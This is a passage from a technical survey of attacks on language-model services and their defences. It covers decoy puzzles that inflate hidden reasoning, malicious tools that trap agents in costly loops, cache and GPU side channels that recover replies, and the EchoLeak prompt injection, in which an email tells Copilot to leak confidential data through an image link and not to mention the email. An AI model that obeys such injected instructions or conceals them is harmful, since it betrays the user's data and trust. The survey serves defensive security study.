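The contrast is also unusually sharp because the honest users asked only short factual questions. If they had asked competition mathematics questions instead, the attacker would probably have used about 15% of the computing time rather than 64.3%, based on the average token counts. The simulation is therefore most relevant to services that mainly answer easy questions.

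### Broken problems and very long lists

An attacker can also make a model overthink by giving it a problem that doesn't make sense. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) split mathematics problems into facts and final questions, then used a genetic algorithm to swap these parts between problems or add and remove facts. Over five rounds, the algorithm kept the versions that produced long replies with many signs of hesitation. The attack needed only about 60 requests to each model and no access to its internals.

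The headline 26.1-fold increase applies only to the longest replies from DeepSeek-R1 on the MATH collection, where they grew from 467 tokens to 12,206. Much of that increase doesn't require the algorithm, because problems from which people had removed a necessary fact produced a reply of 6,769 tokens. Other models were less affected. On MATH, average replies grew about fourfold for OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on the easier SVAMP problems, Gemini's grew by only 31%.

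Wang and colleagues give no detection rates. Kumar and colleagues argue that a consistency check would easily catch the garbled problems, though people also send incomplete questions by accident. ThinkTrap, a 2025 attack that also needs only ordinary access, searches for effective prompts by sending many trial requests. Wang and colleagues consider its prompts hard to read, and Kumar and colleagues expect the repeated requests to leave a pattern the provider could detect.

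A simpler way to waste computation is to make ordinary requests that call for a great deal of text, such as the whole of an old book or every item in a huge category. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine kinds of these requests on nine models, with 100 prompts of each kind and four replies to each prompt. The requests produced much longer replies than everyday questions did, and some replies reached the test's limit of 5,000 tokens.

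Feiglin and colleagues call this behaviour "overflow", but often the model is only doing what the user asked. The results make it harder to define an attack by the length of the reply, since a student who wants 1,000 practice questions and an attacker who wants to waste money may send the same request. An application's operator can see the excess in the reply, but may learn about hidden reasoning only from the bill.

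### Limiting the damage

Since an attack can look like a legitimate hard question, the most dependable defences limit the work done for every request. Gu and colleagues call this a work budget. They distinguish between limiting the work that enters a computationally intensive stage and limiting the results that leave it. Restricting a reasoning model's visible answer to 200 words, for example, does not stop the model from generating thousands of hidden tokens first.

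**Output caps** limit the total number of tokens a model generates for a request, including its reasoning. In the server simulation, a cap of 4,000 tokens more than halved the attacker's share of computing time compared with a cap of 32,000. But it would also cut off answers to many legitimate mathematics and programming questions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on the competition questions, so even a 16,000-token cap would stop it from finishing many of them. GPT-5 averaged only 2,222 on the same questions, which suggests that operators should set a separate cap for each model.

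Token caps can also change the kind of damage an attack does. If a hidden decoy uses up all the allowed tokens before the model begins its answer, the user gets an empty reply and someone still has to pay for the tokens.

**Reasoning budgets** limit thinking separately, often through a setting for low, medium or high effort. OverThink raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 on low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 on high effort. The proportional increase was slightly larger on low effort, but the attack wasted less than half as many tokens.

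A service could choose the budget automatically, but an attacker may be able to influence that choice through the retrieved text. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the choice only on the user's question. This would probably harm people who ask simple questions about difficult documents, such as whether a long contract lets them leave early.

**Limits on computation** cap each customer's tokens or computing time instead of the number of messages. With an allowance of 50,000 tokens, an attacker could send only two or three average ReasoningBomb puzzles. A legitimate user could ask only about four competition mathematics questions, so heavy users would need a way to buy more. An attacker could open several accounts, but would have to pay for a subscription for each one.

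Per-user allowances work better against ReasoningBomb than against OverThink. OverThink hides a decoy in a web page, so when someone asks an assistant to read the page, the decoy uses up that person's allowance, not the attacker's.

**Filters** are meant to block suspicious requests or documents. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, three commercial or open-source products for detecting harmful or manipulative text caught none of the OverThink attacks, presumably because the decoys contain nothing harmful. A stricter filter would also block people who send puzzles, logic exercises or difficult homework.

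The provider could instead monitor the reasoning and stop it when it strays from the user's question. Kumar and colleagues proposed this defense but did not test it. Developers whose provider hides the reasoning couldn't use it, and it might interrupt legitimate reasoning that takes an unexpected approach.

Feiglin and colleagues tried a milder measure, adding a reminder to every prompt to be concise. This reduced very long replies for all nine kinds of request on most models. However, people who want a full transcript or a detailed explanation would get less than they asked for, and the researchers did not test whether the reminder helps a model resist a hidden puzzle.

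Removing irrelevant retrieved text is the most direct defense against OverThink, because the decoy is unrelated to the question. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o filter MuSR stories before another model read them. With decoys tailored to the story, the filter reduced the amount of reasoning to slightly below normal, but accuracy fell from 60% to either 40% (in the paper's text) or 30% (in its table). With general decoys, the model still did about six times as much reasoning as normal and got every question wrong, apparently because the filter kept the decoy and removed the story.

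Rewording the retrieved text worked better. Reasoning fell to half its normal level with the general decoys, where accuracy was 50%, and rose to only 1.5 times normal with the tailored ones, where accuracy was 40%. All the accuracy figures in this comparison are multiples of ten, so the test may have used very few questions.

Filtering is likely to do the most harm when an answer depends on small clues in a long text, such as a remark in a murder mystery or a footnote in a company's accounts, which may look irrelevant at first. Filtering may also miss attacks that have no separate puzzle to remove. *CODE* (2026) prolongs reasoning by planting contradictions in the documents a model retrieves. There is good reason for a filter to keep contradictory passages about the user's question, because honest sources disagree too.

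## Running up the bill of tool-using agents

An AI agent can run up a large bill even if every reply is short, because it calls its model many times and each call usually charges for the earlier conversation again. Two studies from 2026 show that a malicious tool can exploit this by giving an agent reasons to keep going. The documented losses outside the laboratory appear to be accidental.

Daniel Kelly, Frank Glavin and Enda Barrett defined denial of wallet in 2021 for serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's program on demand and charges for each use. The program may keep running through a flood of requests, but the customer gets a huge bill. Agents are exposed in the same way, except that the provider charges by the token.

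### Paying for the same text again

An agent resends the conversation with each call because the model doesn't remember earlier ones. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers but can still charge for it each time the model processes it.

If a tool result of T tokens stays in the history for n calls, the customer pays for about n × T input tokens. For a result of 10,000 tokens that stays for 40 calls, this is

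10,000 × 40 = 400,000 tokens.

At the hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, the result costs 80 cents instead of the 2 cents for processing it once. A prompt cache can reduce this a lot. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and every call after the first hits the cache, the customer pays the equivalent of 49,000 ordinary tokens, or about 10 cents. If cached text costs half the normal price, the total is 41 cents.

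The cost rises faster when the tool adds new text at every call. The first result goes into all the later calls, the second into one fewer, and so on, so N calls that each return T tokens add

T × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. With 1,000-token results, 40 calls add 780,000 tokens and 80 calls add 3.16 million. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cost.

Some of the extra cost arises without an attacker. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) measured agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Most of their extra input came from resending instructions, tool descriptions, history and recent results. Failed tool calls could make the input grow out of control, because the agent resent everything with each retry.

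### Tool results that keep costing money

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a remote tool that the victim's agent can already use. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account, computer or model. When the agent calls the tool, the tool returns a plausible result with padding and a reason to call again. For example, a document search might report partial matches and point to another page.

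The researchers tried six versions of the attack. Some changed the format of the padding or spread the calls over several tools, while others started with small results and made them larger later. One asked for long written analyses, since output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. The main experiments covered 243 sessions with six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen 3 235B.

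The largest reported increase, 14,293 times, is the ratio of all the input in a session to the input in its first call, not to the input in a normal session. Because the user's opening message was only 2 to 10 tokens long, any long conversation has a high ratio. Ordinary GPT-4o sessions had a median ratio of 36, compared with 5,778 for the simplest attack. For Llama, the simplest attack had a slightly lower median than ordinary sessions because the model soon stopped calling the tool.

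The 69 attack sessions with a listed price cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. Ordinary sessions cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most, though the researchers had prices for only nine.

Most of this difference seems to come from the number of calls. When attacks and ordinary tasks both took four turns and four tool calls, the attacks cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the ordinary tasks. Caching reduced costs by 50% at Mistral but by less than 1% at Groq, where only 2% of the input came from the cache. Caching did not make the attacks stand out from ordinary sessions.

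### What the defences cost in usefulness

Zhang, Xia and colleagues first tested whether an agent could save money by discarding old tool results. They ran the same 12 tasks at two providers under three policies: keep all results in full, delete earlier ones, or replace them with short summaries of the facts. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls. On tasks whose results repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other policies. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded 10 or 11 times out of 12, depending on the provider, while agents that deleted the results succeeded only twice.

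They also built a set of limits that the agent's software checks before the next model call. The middle of their three settings was:

| What the software limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 20,000 per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth of the input | Stops after a jump of more than 10,000 tokens, or a smaller jump that is large compared with the first prompt |
| Tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
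| Spending | 10 cents per session |

When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped every one at all three settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed attacks that stayed below the growth limit. The other limits stopped these before the cost exceeded about 10.5 cents. In live tests, the defence blocked 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two.

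The limits differed in how often they disrupted legitimate work. The growth limit raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions, but the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps. A revised rule, which let an agent continue if its history was not growing suspiciously, removed these interruptions, though the 10-cent cap still stopped seven of the 60 tasks.

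The researchers then tried releasing more money as the agent made progress. The agent started with 10 cents, and its budget could rise to 16 cents after software confirmed that it had completed certain steps. Agents finished 22 of 24 tasks under this policy, compared with 13 under a fixed 10-cent cap. But the researchers did not test a fixed 16-cent cap, which might have done just as well on these tasks. Agents with the fixed cap also finished more tasks when that policy ran second (9 of 12) than when it ran first (4 of 12), perhaps because the cache already held some of the text. Confirming progress is also harder outside a test, where a task may not have steps that software can check.

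### Tools that send the agent in circles

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, made 14 malicious tools that direct an agent from one call to the next, using requests that look reasonable individually but together form a loop. One group imitates a quality-control process. Each tool directs the agent to the next stage, such as validation or refinement, and the last sends it back to the beginning. Other tools require repeated confirmations or add irrelevant subtasks.

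The researchers gave Qwen Code, a coding agent, these tools alongside 44 ordinary ones and had it work on seven programming problems. The table shows the agent's average token use with five models.

| Model | Tokens without malicious tools | Tokens with them | Increase in tokens | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 2.6 times |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 27.5 times |
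| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 9.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 7.1 times |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 10.4 times |

MiniMax-M2 had the largest proportional increase in token use, but GLM-4.6 used about five times as many tokens as MiniMax-M2 under attack. At $2 per million tokens without a cache discount, the average problem on GLM-4.6 would have cost about $68 under attack, compared with 67 cents normally. On one problem, its token use rose 971-fold.

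A simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools used up to 14.6 times as many tokens. Its accuracy on difficult science questions barely changed for most models, so an operator who monitored only answer quality could miss the attack. But on a programming test, three models fell below 10% accuracy.

These figures depend on very high limits. Lee and colleagues allowed 1,000 turns per session and up to 20 successive tool calls per turn, and did not test stricter limits. By comparison, the three agent systems in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) stop after 25 to 40 steps or rounds. Lee and colleagues also tested only models with publicly available weights, partly because attacking commercial services could violate their terms of use.

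### Accidents outside the laboratory

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) contains the largest collection of real cases. Khan searched public GitHub reports from 21 popular projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 possible cases, 110 met the criteria, and 63 of these were confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026. The others were mainly requests for spending controls and developers' admissions that a control was missing.

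A single user's loss of about $2,150 was the largest reported and makes up most of the money recorded in the catalogue. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code. Khan chose projects and reports that showed signs of budget problems, so we can't use the catalogue to estimate how common overruns are or what a typical one costs.

Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails, were the most frequent cause, with 27 of the 110 cases. Another 22 cases involved costs that users couldn't see properly, 13 involved growing histories, and 11 involved agents that passed work to several others without controlling the combined spending. Two people independently sorted the cases and agreed only moderately on the causes, so these counts are approximate.

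Other research has found the same weaknesses. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of real projects for loops that might never end. Missing limits on retries, tool calls or conversation turns accounted for 47 of its findings (69%). *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents readily started background processes with no stopping point, even when the user's request was harmless.

None of the causes in Khan's catalogue is an attack. Attacks may still have happened, since a victim might mistake a malicious tool for a faulty one, and a company might not report an attack on a public site. Lee and colleagues note that malicious MCP packages have already appeared in a public software registry, so attackers have a way to distribute such tools, but they give no example of a package that ran up a victim's bill. The evidence for deliberate denial-of-wallet attacks on agents therefore still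 comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

One reason may be that wasting someone else's money usually earns the attacker nothing. This could change if attackers can use the computation themselves. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LeechHijack, an attack that makes an agent do the attacker's work while its answers still look normal.

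### Limiting the total

A cap on the length of each reply helps against prolonged reasoning, but it does not limit an agent's total cost because it restricts neither the number of calls nor the input to each one. Suppose every reply reaches a cap of 500 tokens and every tool result is 1,000 tokens. After 40 calls, the agent has written 20,000 tokens, but resending the history with each call has used 1.17 million input tokens.

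Making the model less wordy doesn't solve this either. Lee and colleagues tried blocking words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often begin another round of reasoning. The malicious tools still increased token use by up to 15 times, because they added calls instead of making each call longer.

The most direct control is a spending limit on each run, enforced by the software that calls the model. The model can't reliably enforce the limit itself, because the attacker's text may cause it to continue. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap acts too late to stop a single runaway task, since the task may finish before the system adds up the spending.

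The software should also check the limit before each call. Khan found that programs that checked afterwards allowed one call too many. It is safer to reserve the highest likely cost in advance and refuse the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. However, Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse calls that the budget would have covered. Hidden reasoning makes the estimate even less reliable.

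Agents that share a budget can overspend it if they check the balance at the same time. If two agents both check when $1 remains, each may spend 80 cents. In Khan's test of this mistake, all 30 runs exceeded the limit, but none did when the program made each agent wait its turn to update the budget.

A limit on the number of calls is easier to set but doesn't determine the total cost, because some calls cost far more than others. It works better alongside a limit on the length of the history. With limits of 40 calls, 50,000 input tokens per call and 500 tokens per reply, a task can use at most 2.02 million tokens. Operators will need higher limits for long tasks, which also lets an attacker waste more tokens.

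Software can also check for repeated tool calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each tool call with the last 20 and detects a loop within three identical calls. This should catch many accidental loops, but it would probably miss some of Lee and colleagues' attacks, in which the agent moves between tools and changes what it sends them.

Trimming tool results reduces the cost of each later call but can remove something the agent needs. A maintainer of the open-source agent framework smolagents told users that the project had decided against trimming because it could cause unnoticed errors. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), shortening very long histories halved token use but reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Some agents then repeated earlier calls to recover what they had lost. The $235 Claude Code bill involved a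 similar loop, in which the program kept shortening its own history.

Alerts are useful for problems that develop slowly. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, a guide to the company's software for managing agents, describes how to cap each agent's spending and get a warning before the agent reaches the cap. A warning might have saved much of the $235 that Claude Code spent over four days. It would help less against the malicious tools that made GLM-4.6 use 33.8 million tokens per problem, because those runs averaged only 15 minutes.

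## Leaks on the machine that runs the model

People who run a model on their own computer pay no token bill, share no prompt cache with strangers and don't need to send their conversations across a network. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make this fairly easy, and people often do it for privacy. But other programs on the computer share its processor and graphics card with the model, and researchers have used both to recover the model's replies.

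### Watching another program through the cache

The smallest of a processor's caches, called L1, typically has 64 sections known as sets. The address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. A spying program can exploit this in two ways:

- Flush+Reload works on memory that both programs share, such as the code of a common software library. The spy removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits and then times how long it takes to read the piece again. A fast read means another program has just used it.
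- Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The spy fills the cache with its own data, waits and then reads the data back. A slow read means another program has pushed the spy's data out of that set.

Both techniques reveal which memory locations a program used, but not what they contained.

Each processor core has its own L1 cache, so the spy must run on the same core as its victim. Many processors allow this because each core can run two programs at once, a feature Intel calls Hyper-Threading.

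### Reconstructing replies from text lookups

A language model outputs each token as a number, and software on the CPU then looks up the matching text in a table. *Detokenization Leaks*, published in September 2026, reconstructs replies from the traces these lookups leave in the CPU's L1 cache. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2024 token-length attack.

Suppose each table entry takes 32 bytes and the table starts at the beginning of a memory page, which holds 4,096 bytes. Each cache set covers 64 bytes of the page, so the set for token number r is

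(32 × r mod 4,096) ÷ 64, rounded down.

Tokens 1,000 and 1,001 both fall in set 52, as does every token whose number differs from either by a multiple of 128. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each set has about 2,000 candidates. The traces are also noisy because other activity on the core uses the same sets. A classifier that tried to identify tokens from individual traces was right less than 1% of the time.

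To reduce the noise, the researchers used Flush+Reload to detect when the lookup code was running and measured the cache only at those moments. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, they detected 97.7% with no false alarms. They sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups and gave each group a symbol. About 75% of traces ended up in the right group. Finally, they trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into text, much as the 2024 attack translated token lengths.

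The attacker has to learn the groups by sending prompts to the victim's model and recording the traces. This took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts, or about three hours with 7,650 ordinary questions, which worked almost as well and would look less suspicious. The attacker must start again whenever the model's software restarts, because the table moves to a different place in memory.

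### How much text the attack recovered

The main tests used an Intel laptop and an Intel desktop and covered two software libraries, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's, on which many local AI applications depend. The table shows the share of replies counted as recovered, with the range across computers and libraries.

| Type of reply | Phi-3-mini, opening | Phi-3-mini, whole reply | Llama 3, opening | Llama 3, whole reply |
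|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55–62% | 84–87% | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | 64–85% | 90–93% | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Computer code | 85–90% | 88–96% | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Llama 3 was harder to attack, which the researchers attribute to its vocabulary being four times as large as Phi-3-mini's.

These figures overstate how much an attacker could read. A language model judged the reconstructions, and for general questions it was told to accept a guess that captured the topic, structure or style of the original, even partially. It accepted a guess about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" for a reply about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. A long reply has more places where a guess can partly match, which may explain why whole replies usually scored higher than openings. Exact matches were much rarer. For general questions, the attack recovered 3% to 18% of openings exactly,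 and fewer than 1% of whole replies.

The main tests were also easier than a live attack. The researchers recorded the lookup of each token 50 times and combined these recordings to match existing replies. When they attacked OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, as it ran Phi-3-mini, they recovered 30% of openings, compared with 62% in the equivalent main test. The victim's questions still came from the same collection as the attacker's training data. On a newer Intel processor, the attack recovered 38% of openings for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3. The researchers did not test AMD or Apple processors.

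Missed or misread lookups weakened the attack gradually. When the researchers deleted, inserted or changed symbols at random with a probability of 15%, the share of openings recovered fell from 58% to about 30%.

### What earlier attacks required

Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Two 2025 attacks, *I Know What You Said* and Spill the Beans, monitor these lookups. They can identify tokens much more precisely because they use Flush+Reload on the embedding table itself. A third attack, MoEcho, targets mixture-of-experts models and monitors which experts the model uses.

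| Attack | What it observes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| *I Know What You Said* | Embedding lookups | Lookups on the main processor and shared access to the model's data |
| Spill the Beans | Embedding lookups | Lookups on the main processor and shared access to the model's data |
| MoEcho, graphics version | Choice of experts | A mixture-of-experts model and access to the graphics processor's performance counters |
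| MoEcho, main-processor version | Choice of experts | A mixture-of-experts model, shared access to the experts' data and a place on the victim's core |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | Text lookups | Shared library code and a place on the victim's core |

When the whole model fits in graphics memory, the embedding lookups happen there and leave no trace in the main processor's cache. The main-processor version of MoEcho would presumably fail for the same reason if all the experts ran on the graphics card. The graphics version might still work, but neither version can attack a model that has no experts, such as Llama 3. The detokenization attack works in more set-ups because the text lookup stays on the main processor wherever the model runs. However, the attacker must run on the victim's core, which the embedding attacks don't require.

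### LeftoverLocals: memory that was never cleared

Graphics processors have leaked replies much more directly. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw (CVE-2023-4969) involving local memory, a small, fast area where a graphics program keeps the data it is working on. On affected devices, this data stayed in place after the program finished, and the next program could read it.

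On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each task left about 5.5 megabytes. The test model had about 33 layers, so one query leaked

33 × 5.5 ≈ 181 megabytes.

The attacker had to reconstruct the reply because the leaked data did not contain it as text. The attacker used leaked fragments of the model's weights to identify the public model the victim was running, and obtained a copy. The attacker then searched the leaked data for the 4 kilobytes of numbers entering the model's last layer and ran that layer on them to find each token. The recovered replies had a few missing, repeated or wrong words.

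For this demonstration, Trail of Bits replaced one of llama.cpp's calculation routines with its own version, which kept all 4 kilobytes in local memory. The company wrote that a more complicated method could achieve the same result without replacing the routine, but did not demonstrate one.

The same numbers may also reveal the prompt, because they summarise all the text the model has processed so far. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), a study of small devices, trains a language model to reconstruct a prompt from a single list of these numbers.

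The company tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the flaw in devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it in some Imagination graphics processors.

| Maker | Situation in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in the A17 and M3 processors, but still present in an M2 MacBook Air |
| AMD | Still affected, with possible fixes under investigation |
| Qualcomm | Update available for some devices |
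| Imagination | Fix released in December 2023 |

Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the tests found no leak on Intel's.

LeftoverLocals is closer to an ordinary memory flaw than to a timing channel, because the attacker reads the victim's data directly instead of inferring it from delays. It is also easier to fix, by overwriting local memory with zeros before each GPU program ends. Developers have to check that the compiler doesn't remove this step, since it may treat it as unnecessary. Clearing memory doesn't stop a cache attack, because the attacker never needs to read the victim's data.

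### What the attacker already has

The cache attacks and LeftoverLocals require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. On a typical desktop computer, a program running under the user's account can usually open that user's files, which may include saved conversations with the model, and it may also be able to record what the user types. An attacker who has installed malicious software on a home computer therefore has easier ways to spy on conversations than measuring the cache.

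Side channels matter more on systems that keep programs apart, such as phones or servers shared by several users. Trail of Bits showed that LeftoverLocals could get past containers, which many servers use to separate programs. The detokenization attack may be harder to run across such barriers, because the attacker needs precise timing and the ability to send prompts to the victim's model.

### Keeping out the owner of the server

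On a rented server, the attacker could be the company that owns the machine. Confidential computing hardware is designed to protect customers from that company by encrypting their data in memory while programs use it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia offers similar protection in its H100, H200 and Blackwell graphics processors.

The loss of speed from confidential computing is now fairly small. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on H100 processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings can bring Blackwell processors almost to normal speed. Microsoft, Google and Meta are deploying confidential computing for language models, and Meta uses it to summarise WhatsApp messages.

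The encryption hides what is in memory, but the server's owner can still find out which addresses a program uses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this to recover prompts from machines protected by TDX. The attack targets the tokenizer, which uses the main processor to look up pieces of the prompt in a table. TDX lets the server's owner temporarily block parts of the customer's memory, and the hardware notifies the owner whenever the customer's software tries to use a blocked part. Timing the cache narrows the location to 64 bytes, which is often enough to identify the piece of text.

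The attack recovered 287 of 500 questions perfectly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. It also recovered complete credit card details from 79% of 500 invented customer profiles with Llama 3.2 and 94% with Gemma 3. After about six hours of preparation, it needed to observe each prompt only once. Hornetz and colleagues ran the models on the main processor of a single-core machine, so a busy commercial server might be harder to trace. Adding a graphics processor wouldn't by itself remove the leak, because the tokenizer would normally stay on the main processor.

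The chip makers leave this problem largely to software developers. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the protected machine can prevent the attack by following the company's guidance. AMD's notice of the same name describes the techniques as already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

There may be other leaks. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, notes that researchers had not systematically studied side channels from the KV cache or speculative decoding inside this hardware. Encrypting memory doesn't change the size or timing of the packets a service sends, so it doesn't protect against the network attacks on streamed replies.

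### Hiding the lookups

Turning off Hyper-Threading stops the detokenization attack by preventing the spy from sharing a core with the model's software, but it can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. Restarting the software or shuffling the table is less disruptive, but the attacker may need only six minutes to learn the new layout.

A more thorough defence makes the pattern of memory use independent of the token. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) can do this by storing the table in a secret random order and reading each position at most once before reshuffling. If the program needs an entry again, it takes a copy from a small private store and reads a dummy position in the table, so an observer still sees only random positions.

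Reshuffling the table takes time. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps several shuffled copies, so it can use one while reshuffling others. It also lets the graphics processor start on the beginning of a prompt while the main processor is still splitting the rest into tokens.

The OTRO tests used four models on a server with TDX and an H100. A common ORAM design made the time to first token 3.1 times as long on average. With OTRO, three of the models took about twice as long as normal for prompts of 2,000 words, but 2% to 4% less time than normal for prompts of 100,000 words. The gain came from overlapping the work of the two processors. Without that overlap, OTRO added 24% to 71% to the normal time at that length. An unprotected service could presumably use the same method to run faster. The fourth model processed prompts too quickly for OTRO to keep up, so long prompts took 1.4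 to 1.9 times as long as normal.

Protecting the text lookups in replies was much easier because the model produces tokens one at a time. The protection changed the time between tokens by less than 1% and used 50 to 68 megabytes of extra memory. The same method should hide the traces that the detokenization attack uses on home computers, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on a server.

ORAM doesn't hide the length of a prompt. In a collection of 20,000 prompts, an observer who had the whole list and knew only the length of the victim's prompt could narrow it down to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely candidates on average, or about two for prompts longer than 500 bytes. An operator can make prompts harder to tell apart by padding them to a few standard lengths.

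## What the cases share, and how they differ from prompt injection

The table lists the nine cases. Its setting column gives the most realistic system on which researchers have shown each attack working. A demonstration doesn't mean anyone has used the attack against real victims.

| Case | Attacker's position | What the attacker observes or drives up | What the attacker learns or the victim loses | Strongest setting | State of the repair |
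|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token lengths | Network observer | Size of each streamed message | Topic and sometimes wording of a reply | Commercial service | Major providers pad, but applications built on them may lose the padding |
| Whisper Leak | Network observer | Sizes and timing of records | Whether a conversation is about a chosen topic | Commercial service | Some providers pad, others declined to act |
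| Agent traffic | Network observer | Bursts, pauses and data volume | Which agent someone uses, or its task | Commercial service | No well-tested defence |
| Speculative decoding and answer length | Network observer, or a company that writes part of the prompt | Packet sizes, gaps and total time | Topic or language, and in one test a hidden number | Commercial service for topics, open-source models for the number | Padding works at a cost in data, and steady release of tokens is a proposal |
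| Shared prompt caches | Another tenant | Delay, order of replies or count of cached tokens | Whether someone sent a known text | Commercial service | Largest providers separate customers, but some resellers don't |
| Disguised cache hits | Another tenant | Timing of requests queued behind a test | Whether someone sent a known text | Open-source server | Separate caches work, but several disguises fail |
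| Long reasoning | Ordinary customer, or author of a document | Reasoning tokens | Money and server capacity | Commercial service | Caps limit the damage |
| Agent bills | Supplier of a malicious tool | Number of calls and length of history | Money | Commercial models in a test harness | Spending limits work in tests |
| Local machines | Another program, or the server's owner | Use of processor caches, or uncleared memory | Replies or prompts | Laboratory, on ordinary hardware and software | Updates for some devices, and research prototypes that hide lookups |

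Most of these attacks are possible only when the amount of work or data varies with the content and someone else can see the difference or has to bear the extra load. A shared prompt cache meets both conditions because repeated text takes less work to process and another customer can time the result. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents that timing, and turning off caching removes the difference in work.

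McDonald and Bar Or trace earlier attacks to three features of language model services: models write one token at a time, services stream the tokens to users, and encryption preserves the tokens' size. These features explain the network attacks well, but the cache attacks also need customers to share a server, and the attacks on local machines need programs to share hardware.

These attacks exploit features that are working as intended. Providers use caching and speculative decoding to save time and money, and they let models reason for longer on hard problems because the answers improve. Making every request look the same usually gives up part of these benefits.

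Two cases fit this explanation only loosely. Token lengths leak because some words are longer than others, even if the model does the same work for each. LeftoverLocals would have exposed data even if every query had taken the same time.

### An observer on the network and an email to Copilot

Prompt injection can also expose private information, but it works differently. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant about a planned merger. An observer on the office network can at best estimate the topic from the encrypted reply. The observer sends nothing to the assistant and does not change its answer.

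EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker obtain the text itself. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the published reports:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot.
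2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the employee's messages and files for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request for the image carries the details to the attacker's server.

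The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen what looked like a broken image. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't reveal the cause. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". The email came from outside the company, but its instructions directed a program with access to the company's internal data.

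Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice in June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attack on any of them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is fair in the sense that researchers showed it worked on a product companies were using, though no actual theft is known.

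The observer needs a place on the network and example traffic, and can never be sure that a guess is right. The EchoLeak attacker needed only an email address, but then had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

### Five differences

The table adds a customer who tests a shared cache, because that attacker does send text to a model.

| Question | Network observer | Customer testing a shared cache | EchoLeak |
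|---|---|---|---|
| Must the attacker's text reach the model? | No | Yes, in the attacker's own requests | Yes, in the victim's request |
| Does the model behave differently towards the victim? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the victim's conversation log show anything? | No | No | Yes, if it keeps the retrieved email and the full answer |
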